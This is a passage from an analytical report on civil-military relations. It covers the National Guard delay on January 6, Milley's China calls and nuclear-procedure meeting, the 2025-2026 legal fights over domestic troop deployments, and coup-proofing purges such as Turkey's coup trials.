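| 3:04 | Miller approves the activation of the whole District Guard |
| 4:32 | Miller approves sending it to the Capitol |
| 5:08 | Walker receives permission to go |
| 5:20 to 5:40 | The first Guard members arrive |

At least 135 Guard members were ready to move by 2:50. They could not have stopped the rioters from breaking in, but they could have helped the police during some of the worst fighting.

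Lieutenant General Walter Piatt, the director of the army staff, did most of the talking for the army on the 2:30 call. Sund and several others remembered him objecting to the "optics" of soldiers at the Capitol. Piatt did not recall using that word, but agreed he had said sending the Guard there was not his best military advice. He suggested that the Guard relieve police officers elsewhere. Piatt had no power to approve or refuse the request, and McCarthy had already run to Miller's office to get approval.

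Miller gave his approval at 3:04, but McCarthy did not treat this as permission for the troops to go straight to the Capitol. He went to the city's police headquarters to work out a plan while the troops waited on their buses. Walker considered sending them anyway. According to the committee's report, as quoted by CNN (2022), he told his lawyer, "we're going to go, and I'm just going to shoulder the responsibility." He thought about resigning the next day, but he waited.

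To protect the legislature, Walker would have had to disobey his superiors by sending troops, whereas South Korean officers in 2024 could protect theirs by refusing to act against it. The duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders did not help Walker, because an order to wait for a plan is lawful.

### Who was responsible for the delay

The Defense Department's inspector general concluded in November 2021 that officials "did not delay or obstruct" the response. According to the report, McCarthy called Walker at about 3:05 and again at about 4:35, which would make Walker responsible for some of the lost time. Walker denied receiving permission before 5:08.

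Colonel Earl Matthews, a lawyer who had been beside Walker during the 2:30 call, wrote a rebuttal, *An Analysis of a Recent DoD Inspector General Investigation and Other Matters* (2021). He called the report inaccurate and imprecise, and accused two army generals of lying about what they had said on the call. Matthews and other members of the District's Guard gave their account again at a 2024 hearing, published as the Committee on House Administration's *Three Years Later* (2024).

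The January 6th Select Committee, which had seven Democratic and two Republican members, agreed with the inspector general on the main point, saying it had "no evidence that the delay was intentional", according to *Guard Deployment Wasn't Intentionally Delayed on Jan. 6, House Committee Finds* (2022). But its evidence supports Walker's account of the phone calls. McCarthy said he had passed on the permission through Brigadier General Chris LaNeve, and three army officials, including LaNeve, gave three different versions of that call. The Daily Beast's *Trump's Top Army Goon's Jan. 6 Fiasco Role Exposed* drew attention to the dispute in August 2026, when LaNeve was the army's acting chief of staff.

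In March 2026 Barry Loudermilk, the Republican chairman of the House Select Subcommittee to Investigate the Remaining Questions Surrounding January 6, 2021 (2026), asked the inspector general for a corrected report. He pointed out that McCarthy himself had testified that a member of his staff made the calls. Loudermilk blamed the delay on the Pentagon's restrictions, which he said had caused "command paralysis", and noted that nobody had produced the plan McCarthy was supposedly writing.

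Confusion between McCarthy and Walker, on top of rules that required several approvals, most likely explains why two more hours passed after 3:04. Pion-Berlin and colleagues, writing before the committee reported, attributed the delay to Trump alone, because he watched the attack on television and ignored pleas for help. Trump could have hurried the Pentagon, but his inaction cannot explain those two hours, because Miller already had the authority to send the Guard and used it without him.

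### Whether fear of looking political slowed the response

Army leaders were worried about how it would look to have soldiers at the Capitol. McConville told the committee they had kept troops away from the building because of the December 18 statement. Miller had feared that Trump would invoke the Insurrection Act and misuse the military. He said sending troops to the Capitol before the attack, without a request from civil authorities, would have reinforced the story that the military meant to overturn the election.

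Before January 6, this fear was reasonable. The president could have taken direct command of any Guard members posted at the Capitol, and Trump had talked before of using troops at home. A visible force might also have alarmed the public. But after the mob broke in and the Capitol Police asked for help, which the law allowed the Guard to give, refusing was no longer neutral. Piatt's advice on the 2:30 call suggests that some generals were slow to see this.

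Still, only 34 minutes passed between the start of that call and Miller's approval. The wait for a plan and a clear order took another two hours, and nobody has shown that officials prolonged it to avoid bad publicity. The fear of bad publicity probably did more harm earlier, by leaving the Guard with few troops, far away and bound by rules not designed for an emergency. Some of the delay therefore resulted from the effort to keep soldiers out of the election. A plan agreed in advance for defending Congress at its own request might have prevented that delay without putting troops at Trump's disposal.

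### The Joint Chiefs' memorandum and what the military prevented

On January 12 Milley and the seven other Joint Chiefs sent a memorandum to everyone in the armed forces. They described the riot as an assault on Congress and the constitutional process, and wrote that any act to disrupt that process was "against the law". They also said that "President-elect Biden will be inaugurated" on January 20.

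The memorandum mattered for the eight days left before the inauguration because it showed soldiers who doubted the election result that their commanders accepted it. It could not affect the count, since Congress had already certified Biden's victory early on January 7. About 25,000 Guard members protected the inauguration, which passed peacefully.

Judges and other civilian officials refused what Trump asked of them after the 2020 election. Judges rejected dozens of lawsuits over the election, Georgia's secretary of state would not "find" the votes Trump asked for, Justice Department leaders would not endorse his fraud claims, and Vice President Mike Pence would not throw out electoral votes. Military leaders never received an order to seize voting machines or rerun an election, so nobody knows whether every commander would have refused one. Pion-Berlin and colleagues, who class the events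 of January 6 as an attempted self-coup, therefore give the armed forces too much credit when they conclude that without military backing it was "destined to fail".

The military's stance was probably the main obstacle to the plans that needed soldiers. Troops holding voting machines in several states could have given Pence or Republican legislators an excuse to postpone the count. Trump may have dropped the draft order because his lawyers opposed it, but he also had little reason to expect the army to cooperate. That left him dependent on Pence and the crowd. When Pence refused and the crowd attacked, police officers defended the Capitol for hours before the Guard arrived.

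### Milley's calls to General Li

In September 2021 the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa reported in their book *Peril* that Milley had twice called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, around the time of the election. They quoted him as telling Li, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." Senator Marco Rubio accused Milley of contemplating a treasonous leak and asked Biden to fire him.

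Milley gave Congress a dated list of contacts in *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders*. Chinese officials were worried that the United States would provoke a conflict before the election, and on October 22 Esper told Milley to contact Li. Eight people sat in on the October 30 call, and Milley's staff sent a summary to the defense secretary's office the same day. On December 31, China asked for a second call. The Pentagon's China office reviewed Milley's talking points, and eleven people attended the call on January 8.

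Miller, who was acting secretary by then, told Fox News that he "did not and would not ever authorize" such secret calls, and accused Milley of insubordination. Yet according to Milley's timeline, Miller had approved a framework on December 14 that prioritized the chairman's contacts with Chinese leaders. Both men may be right, since an acting secretary can approve a general policy without clearing a particular call. But Miller's own officials helped prepare the call, which undercuts his description of it as secret.

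A former senior official told The Washington Times (2021) that nobody knew of any intelligence about Chinese fears of an attack, even from the president's daily intelligence brief. Milley testified that the brief had included such intelligence and offered to show it to members of Congress.

Milley's remarks to Li are harder to judge. *Milley defends call to 'very nervous' Chinese officials* (Schogol, 2021) reports on a House hearing where Milley recalled telling Li that tensions would build before any war, that officials would be calling back and forth, and "I'll probably give you a call." Representative Vicky Hartzler told him he should resign for that alone. A general should not promise an adversary a warning, but Milley said the remark was part of an argument that no surprise attack was coming, which he said was also Trump's position. The October call is weak evidence of a breach of civilian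 control, because a civilian secretary ordered it and Milley was conveying what he understood to be the president's intentions.

### The meeting on nuclear procedures

Later on January 8, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called Milley to ask whether Trump could launch nuclear weapons. Milley testified that he told her the president alone can authorize a launch but does not carry it out alone, and that he was not qualified to judge the president's mental health. He then met briefly with members of his staff to review the procedures, and told Miller about the call. He denied trying to change the process or put himself in the chain of command.

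Woodward and Costa describe a more troubling meeting, which Milley called because he believed that Trump was in serious mental decline and might order a strike without following procedure. In their account, Milley summoned senior officers from the Pentagon's command center, told them not to act on the president's orders without involving him, and had each one confirm it. He compared this to the precautions Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly took in 1974, when he feared what President Nixon might do.

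Senator Charles Grassley rejected the comparison between Milley and Schlesinger because Schlesinger was a civilian just below the president in the chain of command. He argued in the Senate that Schlesinger had kept nuclear authority under civilian control, while Milley had allegedly inserted the military into it (Congressional Record, 2022). Senator Grassley's office (2025) also released letters questioning why Milley needed precautions if, as he had testified, he was certain Trump did not intend to attack China. One possible answer is that Milley judged Trump's intentions toward China in October, but took precautions after January 6 against erratic behavior. If so, he was less sure of the president than his testimony suggested.

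Milley's defenders point out that the chairman has a recognized role in the nuclear launch process. *Did Gen. Mark Milley overstep on nuclear launch meeting, call to China?* (Greenberg and Jacobson, 2021) notes that Pentagon guidelines include him in the discussion before an attack. Milley's memorandum quotes the rule that the president's communications with combatant commanders go through the chairman "unless otherwise directed". It was therefore proper for Milley to remind officers to include him. But the rule also lets a president leave the chairman out. If Milley told officers to do nothing without him even then, he claimed a veto that the law does not give him.

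The public evidence does not settle which of these Milley did. In August 2022, Grassley and Representative Jim Banks asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. The inspector general, Robert Storch, read four books, Milley's testimony and hundreds of pages of records, some of them classified. He replied in a two-page letter that further inquiry was not warranted, but did not explain why (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2023).

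### Milley since 2025

On January 20, 2025, his last day in office, Biden pardoned Milley, who had retired in 2023, to protect him from prosecution under Trump. A pardon does not prevent administrative penalties, and eight days later Defense Secretary Hegseth suspended Milley's security clearance and withdrew the security detail he had because of threats from Iran. Hegseth also ordered the inspector general to examine Milley's conduct to help him decide whether to reconsider Milley's retirement rank, according to PBS News (2025). Hegseth's chief of staff, Joe Kasper, said that "undermining the chain of command is corrosive to our national security," according to Axios' *Gen. Milley to lose security detail, clearance and face probe, Pentagon says* (2025).

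Grassley and Banks, by then both senators, welcomed the new inquiry in May 2025 and asked for answers to their old questions once it was finished. They regarded it as overdue accountability, and Storch's unexplained decision gave them some grounds for that view. Serving officers could also conclude that being cleared by one administration's inspector general will not protect them from the next president.

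## US law on domestic troop deployment and its tests in 2025 and 2026

In June 2020, President Trump wanted active-duty troops on the streets, but his advisers objected and he never sent them. In June 2025, early in his second term, he sent Marines and several thousand National Guard members to Los Angeles over the governor's objections. Deployments to other cities followed, and state officials challenged several of them in court. The cases depended on a few old laws that determine when a president may use soldiers at home, and therefore when an order to deploy them is lawful.

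### The ban on military law enforcement

The Constitution leaves it to Congress to decide when a president may deploy the military in a domestic crisis, as Democracy's *The Most Dangerous Law in America* explains. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 reinforces that arrangement by making it a crime to use the federal military to enforce civilian law without express authorization. (A posse comitatus was a group of citizens a sheriff could summon to help keep order.) Law enforcement under Defense Department rules and court tests includes arrests, searches, crowd control and running checkpoints, according to Voss and Hickey's *Tracking Domestic Deployments of the U.S. Military*. Prosecutors have almost never brought charges under the act, so people who think a deployment violates it usually ask a judge for an injunction.

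The act does not cover Guard members under a governor's command, who can make arrests if state law allows it. The ban applies once the president federalizes them, which leaves them with less legal power to police a city than they had under the governor.

Presidents also claim an exception that no statute contains, known as the "protective power". The executive branch says the Constitution itself lets the president use troops to protect federal personnel, property and functions. Mirasola (2023), in a critical history of the idea, describes such deployments as overreach that courts rarely, if ever, examine. Guarding a federal building can come to resemble policing when soldiers extend the perimeter into the street, where they may end up directing traffic and controlling crowds.

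### The Insurrection Act

The main exception Congress has made is the Insurrection Act, a group of laws that began in 1792. It contains four triggers, any of which allows a president to use the regular military as well as the Guard:

| Provision | Condition | State's request |
|---|---|---|
| Section 251 | An insurrection against a state's government | Required from the legislature, or from the governor if the legislature cannot meet |
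| Section 252 | The president considers that unlawful obstructions, gatherings or rebellion make it impracticable to enforce federal law in a state through ordinary court proceedings | Not required |
| Section 253(1) | Violence or a conspiracy deprives people of constitutional rights, and the state cannot or will not protect them | Not required |
| Section 253(2) | Violence or a conspiracy obstructs federal law | Not required |

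Laura Dickinson, a law professor writing for Lawfare in 2024, considers section 253 the most worrying. Its last trigger could in theory cover a small protest that got in the way of federal officers, if two people had conspired to hold it. The section also lets a president respond with the military "or by any other means", which might include private militias.

Government lawyers have long read the act more narrowly. A 1964 Justice Department memo said that the Constitution and tradition limited its broad wording, and a 1975 memo called it a last resort. Dickinson cites a count by the Brennan Center, a legal institute that favors reform, which found that presidents had used the act in only 30 crises in about 230 years. Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson used it against governors who resisted desegregation, but only to enforce federal court orders. Neither the memos nor past practice binds a later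 president, whose lawyers can write a different memo.

### Section 12406 and the National Guard

In 2025 Trump relied instead on a little-known statute, section 12406 of Title 10. It lets the president federalize a state's Guard in three situations:

1. A foreign nation has invaded the United States, or there is a danger that one will.
2. There is a rebellion, or a danger of one, against the federal government.
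3. The president is "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law.

The president may call up as many members as he considers necessary. The orders must go "through the governors", but the statute has no provision for a governor's objection.

Voss and Hickey distinguish the authority to mobilize Guard members from the authority for their mission, meaning what they may do once on duty. Earlier administrations treated section 12406 as providing only the authority to mobilize, so the mission needed a separate legal basis. The Trump administration disputed that reading in court and also relied on the protective power.

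If a governor agrees, a president can use that state's Guard under Title 32, which avoids both section 12406 and the Posse Comitatus Act because the Guard members stay under their governor's command. The president can use the District of Columbia's own Guard without anyone's consent, even if the mayor objects.

### The deployments

These were the main deployments of 2025 that raised questions about the military's role in policing:

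| City | Troops | Legal basis claimed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, from June | About 4,000 California Guard members and 700 Marines | Section 12406 and the protective power | Ended in December after court rulings |
| Washington, from August | More than 2,000 Guard members from the District and the states | The president's command of the District's Guard, and Title 32 | A trial judge ruled against it, but an appeals court let it continue into 2026 |
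| Portland, from September | 200 Oregon Guard members, then about 200 from California | Section 12406 | Courts kept the troops from carrying out the mission |
| Chicago, from October | About 300 Illinois and 200 Texas Guard members | Section 12406 | Courts blocked it |
| Memphis, from October | About 150 Tennessee Guard members at first | Title 32, with the governor's consent | A state judge ruled against it, but the troops stayed during the appeal |
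| New Orleans, from December | About 350 Louisiana Guard members | Title 32, at the governor's request | Went ahead |

In January 2026, Trump also threatened to use the Insurrection Act in Minneapolis, where people were protesting an immigration operation. The army put about 1,500 Alaska-based soldiers on standby, but Trump did not send them.

### Los Angeles and the Posse Comitatus trial

The Los Angeles protests began on June 6, 2025, in response to immigration raids. Some protesters threw chunks of concrete at federal officers and rammed the entrance of a federal building with dumpsters. Trump ordered in the National Guard the next day. Fortune (2025) reported that a president had last deployed a state's Guard without the governor's permission in 1965. The government argued that the unrest amounted to a rebellion, or the danger of one, and that Trump could not enforce the law with regular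 forces.

Governor Gavin Newsom sued, and on June 12 Judge Charles Breyer ruled against the government on both points. Breyer defined a rebellion as violent, armed, organized and open resistance to the government as a whole, not to a single policy. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended his order within hours. A week later, a three-judge panel unanimously let Trump keep control of the troops. As Reason (2025) reported, the panel rejected the government's main argument, that no court could review the president's decision. But the judges gave his judgment great deference and thought he had probably met the third condition.

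Breyer then held a trial on whether the troops had broken the Posse Comitatus Act, and on September 2, 2025, he ruled that they had. Soldiers had set up perimeters, blocked traffic and controlled crowds, sometimes during immigration operations where nobody was threatening federal agents. Their training materials had listed a dozen forbidden law enforcement activities, but their superiors had told them that four of these, including crowd control and security patrols, were allowed under a constitutional exception. Breyer found that the exception did not exist. The Ninth Circuit suspended this order too while the government appealed.

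The trial showed how hard it can be for soldiers to recognize an unlawful order. A Guard member who asked whether crowd control was legal would have heard that it was. The duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders offers little help when superiors have already supplied a plausible legal theory.

Meanwhile, the administration issued an August order keeping California troops federalized through Election Day in November, according to the California Attorney General (2025), and a later order extended the deployment into 2026. Only several hundred troops remained by late October (CKPG Today, *Judge orders Trump to end California National Guard troop deployment*, 2025). On December 10, Breyer wrote of Trump's lawyers that "the only check they want is a blank one" and ordered the government to end the deployment and return the troops to Newsom (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California,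 *Order Granting Renewed Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2025).

### Portland and Chicago

In late September 2025, Trump ordered 200 Oregon Guard members into federal service for 60 days to protect an immigration office in Portland that had been the site of protests. Judge Karin Immergut, whom Trump had appointed in 2019, blocked the order on October 4. The recent protests had been small, and Immergut found that the president's description of the city was untethered to the facts. The administration then began moving federalized California troops to Portland instead. Immergut blocked that deployment the next day, according to the California Attorney General's *Trump-Appointed Judge Blocks Trump's Unlawful Redeployment of California National Guard Troops* (2025).

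In *State of Oregon v. Trump* (2025), a Ninth Circuit panel voted two to one on October 20 to suspend the first order. Judge Susan Graber dissented, writing that the decision "erodes core constitutional principles", according to Reason (2025). The full court soon agreed to rehear the case, which set aside the panel's decision. In November, after a trial, Immergut permanently blocked the deployment.

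Trump federalized about 300 Illinois Guard members in early October over Governor JB Pritzker's objections, and Texas Guard members arrived with their own governor's consent. Judge April Perry blocked the deployment on October 9. On appeal, the Seventh Circuit let the troops remain federalized but continued to block their deployment. It agreed that a president deserves great deference on the facts but held that judges alone decide what words like "rebellion" mean. It concluded that "political opposition is not rebellion" (quoted in Croner, 2026, *Presidential Discretion and the Insurrection Act*). The court also found that the protests had not significantly impeded federal officers.

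The government took the case to the Supreme Court, which ruled against it six to three on December 23, 2025. The majority focused on the words "regular forces" in section 12406. The government argued that they meant civilian officers, such as immigration agents, whom protesters were hampering, but the majority thought they probably meant the regular military. On that reading, a president must first have legal authority to use the military to enforce federal law, and then show that the military is not enough. The Posse Comitatus Act usually forbids such use, and the government had named no statute that permitted it in Illinois.

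The protective power did not justify the deployment either. The government had argued that soldiers who protect federal property are not executing the laws, and so do not violate the Posse Comitatus Act. But the third condition applies only when the president needs the Guard to execute the laws, so this argument weakened the government's claim that protecting federal property met the condition.

Croner concludes that the ruling makes the third condition almost useless for immigration enforcement. Within about a week, Trump announced he was withdrawing the Guard from Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago. The Supreme Court did not decide how much deference a president deserves, and its ruling did not affect the Insurrection Act. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result, noted that the majority's reading could lead presidents to use the regular military more and the Guard less. Some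 commentators called the decision a "pyrrhic victory" for that reason.

### Washington, Memphis and New Orleans

On August 11, 2025, Trump declared a crime emergency in Washington and called out the District's Guard. Several Republican governors sent more troops. Trump relied on a clause of Title 32 that lets Guard members perform duties at the request of the president or the defense secretary. Voss and Hickey call this argument novel because it would place almost no limit on the mission.

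Judge Jia Cobb ruled in November that the deployment was probably unlawful. A gunman then shot two members of the West Virginia Guard near the White House, killing one, and Trump responded by ordering 500 more troops to the city. An appeals court suspended Cobb's ruling in December, reasoning that Trump was likely to win because the District is a federal district created by Congress and lacks a state's sovereignty.

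In Memphis and New Orleans, the governors supported the deployments, so the federal government did not have to meet the conditions in section 12406. Local officials could object only under state law. A Tennessee judge found in November 2025 that Governor Bill Lee had probably exceeded his powers, but the troops stayed while the state appealed.

### The Ninth Circuit's decision of October 2026

The Supreme Court's ruling weakened the government's position in California. Davis Vanguard's *Trump Administration Concedes Court Battle over California National Guard* (2026) reports that federal lawyers then withdrew their request to suspend Breyer's December injunction. The Justice Department also tried to drop its appeal against his first order, from June 2025, but the Ninth Circuit refused, according to Moore's *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (2026). Dropping the appeal would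 have spared the government an unfavorable precedent.

On October 23, 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel upheld Breyer's order. The judges found that Trump's claim of a rebellion did not meet the standard of "a colorable assessment within a 'range of honest judgment'", according to Newsroom America's *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment* reports that the majority also found a violation of the separation of powers.

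Law professor Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, welcomed the court's narrow definition of rebellion and its insistence that judges can review decisions to federalize the Guard. Somin read the ruling as granting presidents only limited deference, while the court called its review highly deferential. Both descriptions are fair, because judges give the president wide latitude on disputed facts but do not let a president meet the test by calling ordinary unrest a rebellion.

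In June 2025 the same court had applied much the same test and let the deployment continue. It relied on the third condition, which the Supreme Court has since narrowed. With that condition unavailable, the government had to show a rebellion, and the judges did not think the protests came close to one. The narrower reading of the statute therefore did more to change the result than the degree of deference did.

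The ruling came too late to affect any troops, since the last had left Los Angeles ten months earlier. It concerned only section 12406, so the court did not decide how judges should review a president's use of the Insurrection Act.

### The case for presidential discretion

The government's best authority is *Martin v. Mott*, an 1827 Supreme Court case about a soldier's refusal. Jacob Mott, a New York militiaman, ignored a call to serve during the War of 1812. A court-martial fined him, and when he did not pay, a deputy marshal named Martin seized his mare. Mott sued to get the horse back, arguing in part that no real emergency had justified the call. Justice Joseph Story wrote for a unanimous court that the authority to decide whether an emergency exists "belongs exclusively to the President" and that his decision is "conclusive upon all other persons".

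Executive Functions' *Martin v. Mott Enters the Stage* acknowledges that parts of the opinion seem aimed only at subordinate officers, but notes that Justice Story also called the president the "sole and exclusive judge" of the facts and found no provision for appeal. In *Luther v. Borden* (1849), a case about rival governments in Rhode Island, the Supreme Court read *Mott* as binding judges too. Later decisions cited it when deferring completely to executive officials.

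Practical considerations also support the argument. A president may need to act within hours, on intelligence that a judge has not seen. A local court that misjudged the danger could leave federal officers unprotected or let a defiant governor block the enforcement of civil rights. Police1 reported that White House spokeswoman Abigail Jackson defended the Los Angeles deployment on similar grounds, saying troops had gone in after violent riots that local leaders "refused to stop". Story also thought that frequent elections and watchful legislators would protect the country from a president who abused the power.

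*Don't Fear the Insurrection Act*, published by the Center for Immigration Studies, a group that favors lower immigration, cites the act's critics as evidence that the law gives the president broad discretion. Several of them have called the law a blank check or said that it leaves almost everything to the president.

Croner replies that *Mott* settled less than the government claims. Nobody in the case disputed that there was a foreign invasion, and Story worried mainly that military discipline would suffer if every soldier could decide for himself whether a call-up was justified. The Seventh Circuit made the same distinction. And in *Luther*, the president never called out the militia.

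Soldiers cannot contest a call-up, which is a good reason to let judges review it. If Mott bars both soldiers and courts from questioning the president's judgment, only Congress and the voters can correct an abuse. Story trusted elections to do this, but that does not help if a president uses the troops to interfere with one. Croner, writing in June 2026, feared that Trump would send soldiers to polling stations for the midterm elections on the pretext of stopping a conspiracy. A separate criminal law forbids officers to station troops at polling places, except to repel armed enemies of the United States.

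### Braver's argument from the word "considers"

In *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and Statutory History* (2026), Joshua Braver, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, agrees with the Ninth Circuit's result but thinks it gave the president too much deference. His main concern is what courts would do if a president used the Insurrection Act. Section 252 applies whenever the president "considers" that the courts cannot enforce the law. The other three triggers do not mention the president's view of whether the condition exists, so Braver concludes that judges should decide that for themselves.

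The history supports this reading, according to EconoTimes' *Scholar Says Insurrection Act History Narrows Presidential Deference* (2026). In 1792 the House rejected a proposal to let presidents call out the militia whenever they judged it necessary. In 1861, as southern states seceded, Congress added a phrase about the president's judgment to the trigger concerning court proceedings. In 1871 Congress created new triggers to fight the Ku Klux Klan, but it left that phrase out of those triggers' conditions.

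Section 253 uses the word "considers" only to describe the measures a president may take. According to the Volokh Conspiracy's *The Case Against Deferring to Presidential Invocations of the Insurrection Act* (2026), which reprints Braver's abstract, he would let presidents choose how many troops to send once a court was satisfied that the condition for sending them existed. He also thinks judges should look hardest at section 253, because no other institution has to act before a president can use it.

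The government can reasonably reply that the 1795 law at issue in Mott also did not mention the president's opinion about whether an invasion existed, yet Story still found that the president alone could decide. It can also argue that a later Congress may have assumed courts would read new triggers the same way. Braver responds that the amendments made since 1795 make Mott a poor guide to the current act.

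The second reply is that a president who wanted deference could invoke section 252. Braver accepts that judges would then have to defer more, but he argues that the section applies only when there is a real court order or proceeding that officials cannot enforce by normal means. Resistance alone would not be enough unless the courts themselves had collapsed. This is a sensible limit on a dangerous power, but the Supreme Court has never adopted it, and a president's lawyers would surely contest it.

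### Proposals for a new statute

Several proposals would settle these disputes over old wording by writing clearer rules. In *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work*, Mary McCord (2026), a former Justice Department official, considers the present laws outdated and open to abuse. She would replace them with a single modern statute that sets enforceable limits and provides for judicial review. Critics feared after the Illinois ruling that a president whose legal theory was rejected in court could simply switch to another, and a single statute would make that harder.

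*Reforming the Insurrection Act to Guard Against Abuse* (Goitein and Nunn, 2023) proposes keeping the Insurrection Act but narrowing the grounds for invoking it and specifying what troops may do. According to the Brennan Center, the proposal would require Congress to approve any deployment longer than seven days and allow courts to review it. Goitein and Nunn wanted presidents to keep enough flexibility to respond to an attack like the one on January 6, 2021.

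Another plan, reproduced in Executive Functions' *Trump Threatens to Invoke the Insurrection Act*, would allow up to 30 days before Congress had to vote and create a fast procedure for the vote. It omits a clause on judicial review because existing law would probably let courts hear particular disputes anyway and the Supreme Court would defer heavily to the president.

The 2025 cases are a reason to include that clause, because judges stopped several of the contested deployments and Congress stopped none. A time limit also does little against a self-coup that could be over in a night. For soldiers, the most useful reform may be a precise list of what troops can never do, because they could much more easily recognize an order to do something on it as unlawful. But a president would have to sign any of these bills, or Congress would have to override a veto.

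### Who stopped the deployments

Courts were the main check on the deployments. Judges blocked the Portland and Chicago missions within days and ended the one in Los Angeles after six months. Governors' refusal to cooperate helped make these rulings possible. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois said the Pentagon had told him to call up the state's Guard himself or see Trump do it, and he declined. Governor Tina Kotek of Oregon also objected. Because the governors would not provide troops under Title 32, Trump had to use section 12406, which sets conditions that judges could test. Phil Scott, Vermont's Republican governor, declined a request to send Guard members to Washington, but other governors agreed, so the deployment went ahead without Vermont's troops.

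No known objection by service members stopped any of these missions. In California, the general in charge of the state's Guard relayed the federalization order that Newsom opposed. In Oregon, Brigadier General Alan Gronewold told Guard members that they might have strong feelings about the mission but had sworn to follow the orders of both the president and the governor.

Major General Scott Sherman, who commanded the troops in Los Angeles, came closer to refusal. He testified at the Posse Comitatus trial that he had objected to a plan for an immigration operation in MacArthur Park, and that a Border Patrol chief had then questioned his loyalty to the country. The operation went ahead in July, later than planned, with Guard members in support. Guard officials told reporters that a company commander and a battalion commander had objected to the Los Angeles mission, and that the Guard had reassigned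 them. In Illinois, two Guard members who were running for office said publicly that they would refuse to deploy in Chicago.

Other officers may have objected in private, perhaps with more effect. But soldiers had good legal reason to comply. In June 2025 the Ninth Circuit concluded that Trump had probably acted lawfully in Los Angeles, and it did not rule otherwise until 16 months later. A Guard member who refused to report in the first week would have risked a court-martial, where the judge would have started by presuming that the order was lawful.

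The courts' success also depended on the administration's compliance. It looked for ways around the rulings but withdrew the troops when it lost. If Trump had told commanders to ignore an injunction, they would have had to choose between obeying the president and obeying a judge. They would have had firmer grounds for refusal than Sherman did in July, because Breyer's injunctions applied to the Defense Department, and an officer who knowingly defied one could have been in contempt of court.

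## How elected leaders remake an officer corps

Most of the leaders described so far had to rely on officers already in place. Bolsonaro had less than four weeks left in office when his army commander refused, and Yoon had put people he trusted in only some of the key posts. A leader with more time can change the officer corps first, so that few officers want to refuse an order and those few expect to be alone.

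Such measures are a form of coup-proofing, which Quinlivan (1999) defined as the actions a regime takes to prevent a military coup. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, but Hafez al-Asad, who seized power in 1970, was still in office when Quinlivan wrote. He and the rulers of Iraq and Saudi Arabia gave sensitive posts to relatives or members of their own tribe or sect, built second armies alongside the regular ones, and had several security agencies watch the soldiers and one another. They also trained their regular officers well and spent heavily on all these measures.

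Elected governments also need protection from coups, and many of these tools have lawful versions. But a measure that stops officers from overthrowing a president can also stop them from refusing to help with a self-coup.

### How each tool discourages refusal

Dismissal and forced retirement remove officers who might refuse, and warn the rest. *Double-Edged Swords* (Sudduth, 2026) explains that purged officers lose their troops, their ability to reward subordinates and their contact with other commanders, while former colleagues avoid them for fear of guilt by association. A leader may not need to dismiss many officers. In the earlier example of five colonels, replacing only Colonel A with someone slightly more cautious would make all five obey.

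When leaders promote officers for loyalty, the officer corps has less desire to refuse orders. The general in the earlier example valued refusing at 60. A replacement who valued it at only 20 would obey, because the expected punishment would still be 27. Ambitious officers who dislike the leader also learn to hide it, which makes it harder for them to find one another.

Prosecution increases the penalty officers risk by refusing an order. If the prospect of prison raises the severity of punishment from 100 to 250, the first general's expected punishment rises from 27 to about 68, and the general obeys. Pretrial detention also takes officers out of command before a court has weighed the evidence. When prosecutors bring conspiracy cases, officers may be afraid even to discuss a doubtful order.

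Material rewards give officers more to lose. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* notes that generous funding should make an army less willing to seize power but more capable of doing so. Illegal income ties officers to a leader more closely, because the leader can prosecute them for it if they refuse an order, and a new government might do the same if the leader falls. Officers who compete for the same rewards also have less reason to trust one another.

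Political education changes what officers think their job is. Harig argues that officers' ideas about their proper role help explain how they respond to democratic backsliding. Cadets taught that the army exists to defend a revolution may later see closing an opposition legislature as part of their duty, and may expect their classmates to agree. Political education works slowly because cadets usually take more than twenty years to become generals.

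Surveillance within the ranks makes passive resistance riskier. It also makes it harder for officers to coordinate, because an officer who sounds out a colleague may be talking to an informer. Iraq's Military Security Service had about 5,000 people, which Quinlivan judged enough to place agents in every formation and at every level.

A leader with a rival armed force, such as a presidential guard or heavily armed police, can send it if the army refuses an order. Quinlivan explains that well-trained officers planning a coup assume they may have to defeat the rival force, so they need more units, and each new conspirator makes discovery more likely. Officers who refuse an order do not have to defeat anyone, but their refusal achieves less if the leader can send interior ministry troops to surround the parliament instead.

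### Turkey's coup trials

When Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won Turkey's 2002 election, it had good reason to fear an officer corps that had forced out four governments. It first reduced the officers' power through ordinary reforms, which the European Union was demanding. In 2003, for example, parliament limited the National Security Council to giving advice. Commanders had used the council to press earlier governments. The general staff still tried to block the party's presidential candidate in 2007 with a statement on its website. The government called an early election, and the party won 47% of the vote, up from 34% in 2002.

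The method then changed to criminal prosecution. *Democratic Control and Military Effectiveness of the Turkish Armed Forces* (Eldem, 2017) describes how sympathizers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, then Erdoğan's ally, used their positions in the police and judiciary to pursue two large conspiracy cases. In September 2012 a court convicted 331 serving and retired military personnel of plotting a coup in 2003, allegedly codenamed "Sledgehammer". In August 2013 another court convicted 254 people, including a former chief of the general staff, of belonging to a secret organization called "Ergenekon".

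The cases reshaped the high command before there was a verdict in either one. The government denied promotion to officers under suspicion, and in July 2011 Turkey's top commanders resigned in protest. Erdoğan then gained control of senior appointments. The armed forces lost 68 generals and admirals, a fifth of the total, and the navy lost half its admirals.

Much of the evidence was fake. Files that supposedly dated from 2003 contained traces of software released in 2007. In March 2015 a court acquitted all 236 defendants in the Sledgehammer retrial, VOA reported, and an appeals court overturned the Ergenekon convictions a year later. But a prosecution can work as a purge even if it fails in court, and acquittal did not restore these officers' careers. Of 46 colonels whose promotions the Sledgehammer case had held up, only three were promoted that August.

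### Turkey's purge after July 2016

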